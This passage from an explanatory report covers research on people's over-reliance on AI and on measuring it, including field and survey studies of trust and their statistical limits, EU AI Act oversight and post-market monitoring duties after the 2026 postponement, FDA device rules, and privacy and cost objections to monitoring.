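Few researchers have tracked people's everyday use of AI for months. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* describes one field study, in which Kahr and colleagues found that logistics professionals who worked with an AI planning system came to trust it over time, although they knew it made mistakes. Their trust also depended on how transparent and consistent the system was, and on their own values.

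Trust that grows alongside known faults could be well calibrated, since an expert who knows a planner's faults can trust it for ordinary deliveries and override it before a public holiday. But that trust may still be too high. Measuring trust also can't show whether the professionals are losing the ability to plan without the system, which the paper treats as a separate and largely open question.

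In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and academic staff at a German institute three times over about six months. There were 21 respondents in the first round, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. The share who used AI every day rose from 52.4% in the first round to 95.7% in the third, when all respondents used ChatGPT.

In each round, participants also worked on four maths problems, ranging from calculating a simple percentage to finding the best use of limited resources. They could consult ChatGPT, and those who did said whether they believed the solution was right and whether they could prove it. The published accuracy was 95.2% on the easiest problem, 81.0% on the second, 66.7% on the third and 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, their belief that they had the right answer was 34.6 points higher than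 their accuracy. They were 13.8 points less confident that they could prove it.

If the first gap is real, it is a clear case of over-trust where checking is difficult, but the evidence is thin. The 47.8% is 11 people out of 23, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Only people who had used ChatGPT rated their belief, while the accuracy figure seems to cover everyone, so the gap may partly come from comparing different people. The first three accuracy figures match whole numbers of people out of 21 and the last matches a whole number out of 23, which suggests that the figures come from different rounds. If so, the steady fall in accuracy from problem to problem may partly reflect a change in who took part.

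The study can't show how individuals changed over time either, because some people left and others joined between rounds. It had no comparison group without AI, and Hümmer and colleagues ran no statistical tests. They call it an exploratory pilot and say the results apply best to early users who know AI well. The results don't justify expecting the same from nurses or lawyers, who may have more to lose from a wrong answer and less time to check it.

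People who drop out are a problem for any long study of trust. Suppose half of 100 users rate their trust at 6 out of 7 and the other half rate it at 4, for an average of 5. If 30 of the sceptical users stop using the system and leave the study, the average rises to 5.4 although nobody's trust has changed. Researchers can reduce this error by comparing only people who answered every time, and by asking those who left why they did. They can't remove it completely, because a person who has stopped using a system no longer has any reliance to measure.

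### European rules on oversight and monitoring

Legislators can require companies to collect the data that researchers lack. Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern *high-risk* systems, which include AI used for hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 14 comes closest to addressing over-reliance. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias. A provider could arguably meet the last requirement with a good warning and some training, but users who are aware of the tendency may still over-rely, just as drivers who knew their cars' limits still looked away from the road.

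*Article 72* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release by actively and systematically collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's lifetime. The data must allow providers to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks and follow a written plan.

The article doesn't mention users' reliance. It requires providers to analyse a system's interaction with other AI systems where relevant, but not its interaction with people. One could reasonably argue that this second duty is implied, because providers must keep checking compliance with Article 14, and they can't tell whether human oversight works without studying the people involved. But a provider could equally claim to comply by confirming that the warning and the stop button still work.

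The European Commission could settle this in its guidance on monitoring plans, which will include a template. Adding a line to the template for how often users accept wrong output would turn an implied duty into a practical one. Under the amended article, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt the guidance.

### The postponement of 2026

The Act's dates changed in July 2026, when an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that late technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance had made the rules harder to follow than expected. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first applies to listed uses such as hiring, and the second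 to AI in regulated products. The postponement includes Article 14.

Article 72 may be on a different schedule. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in one group of regulated products. If that is correct, manufacturers of these products must already monitor whether they meet requirements that won't bind them for another two years, and must do so without the Commission's template. They could use the time to record how doctors work with the product now, as a baseline for later comparisons, but Article 72 doesn't require this.

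The amendments also soften some duties. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, companies must still support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The Commission may limit several requirements, including Article 14, for products whose own safety laws offer at least equal protection. This could weaken the protection against over-reliance if those laws don't address it.

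Most of the systems in this report fall outside both articles. Modern mammography software would normally be covered because it is a medical device. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to cars, and 14 and 72 aren't among them. Asking a general chatbot about a headache doesn't make it a high-risk medical system, and a programming assistant isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The ChatGPT update of April 2025 would therefore not have triggered a duty to monitor under Article 72, even if the article had been in force.

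### American rules for medical devices

The United States has no general equivalent. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that it has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures and no general rule requiring organisations that use AI to keep checking that a system still performs as approved. They contrast this with aviation and medicines, where reporting after release is routine.

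Medical devices are a partial exception, because manufacturers have to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA. But reports of harm are a poor way to detect over-reliance. If software gives a mammogram a low score and the radiologist agrees, a cancer found a year later may look like an ordinary miss, and it may not occur to anyone to report the software.

The FDA can ask for more in individual cases, as it did with ImageChecker's post-approval study, but its 2022 guidance on detection software covers performance testing before release. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and included questions about how users interact with them. This suggests the agency recognises the problem, but a request for comments places no duty on anyone. No general FDA rule requires manufacturers to measure how often doctors accept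 wrong output.

### Objections on privacy and cost

Monitoring users' reliance on a system is intrusive, because a researcher can't tell whether people acted on bad advice without knowing what they asked, what the system answered and what they did next. Li and colleagues warn that details people share for separate tasks can become more revealing when combined, and cite research in which language models inferred private attributes from ordinary text. A company with a detailed record of each user's beliefs could also use it to persuade them more effectively. Some people would reasonably accept a small risk of over-trust to avoid such monitoring.

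A company can estimate over-reliance without monitoring every user. If 500 volunteers each make 20 requests a week, they receive 10,000 answers, of which about 100 are wrong at a 1% error rate. Researchers could ask the volunteers what they did with each wrong answer, correct it, and then delete the conversations. One week would give an estimate of how often volunteers relied on wrong answers, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, or more if several errors went to the same person. Volunteers may be more careful than other users, so the estimate would probably be low.

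The Digital Omnibus contains a possible model for such safeguards. It allows companies, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias if no other data would do. They must restrict access to the data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception covers only bias, but legislators could apply the same conditions to studies of over-reliance.

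The other common objection is cost. If checking one output takes five minutes, checking 9,600 takes 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work. Medical or legal answers could take an expert half an hour each, or 4,800 hours in total. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily afford that, but a small hospital can't.

Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, accept that this kind of evaluation may take more resources than a single team has. They propose a shared six-stage procedure and illustrate it with a school chatbot. The school's staff first say what worries them, for example that teachers might leave decisions to the chatbot. Evaluators turn that worry into behaviour they can observe, such as teachers reviewing less of the material, then test for it and keep monitoring it. If many schools counted the same behaviour in the same way, they could pool their results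 and estimate a rate that no single school could estimate alone. The example is invented, so it doesn't show how well the procedure works or what it would cost.

Sharing the work doesn't give a company a reason to publish bad results. Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe that a firm that documents its product's weaknesses helps regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, which it could avoid by saying little. A manufacturer that discovered its users accept 60% of wrong outputs would have created evidence against itself. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification based on results in real use, so that customers could recognise and reward the better products. That would work only if buyers cared about the certificate. If every manufacturer had to report the same figure, none would be at a disadvantage for measuring it first, but each would still have an interest in measuring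 it with errors that its users find easy to spot.
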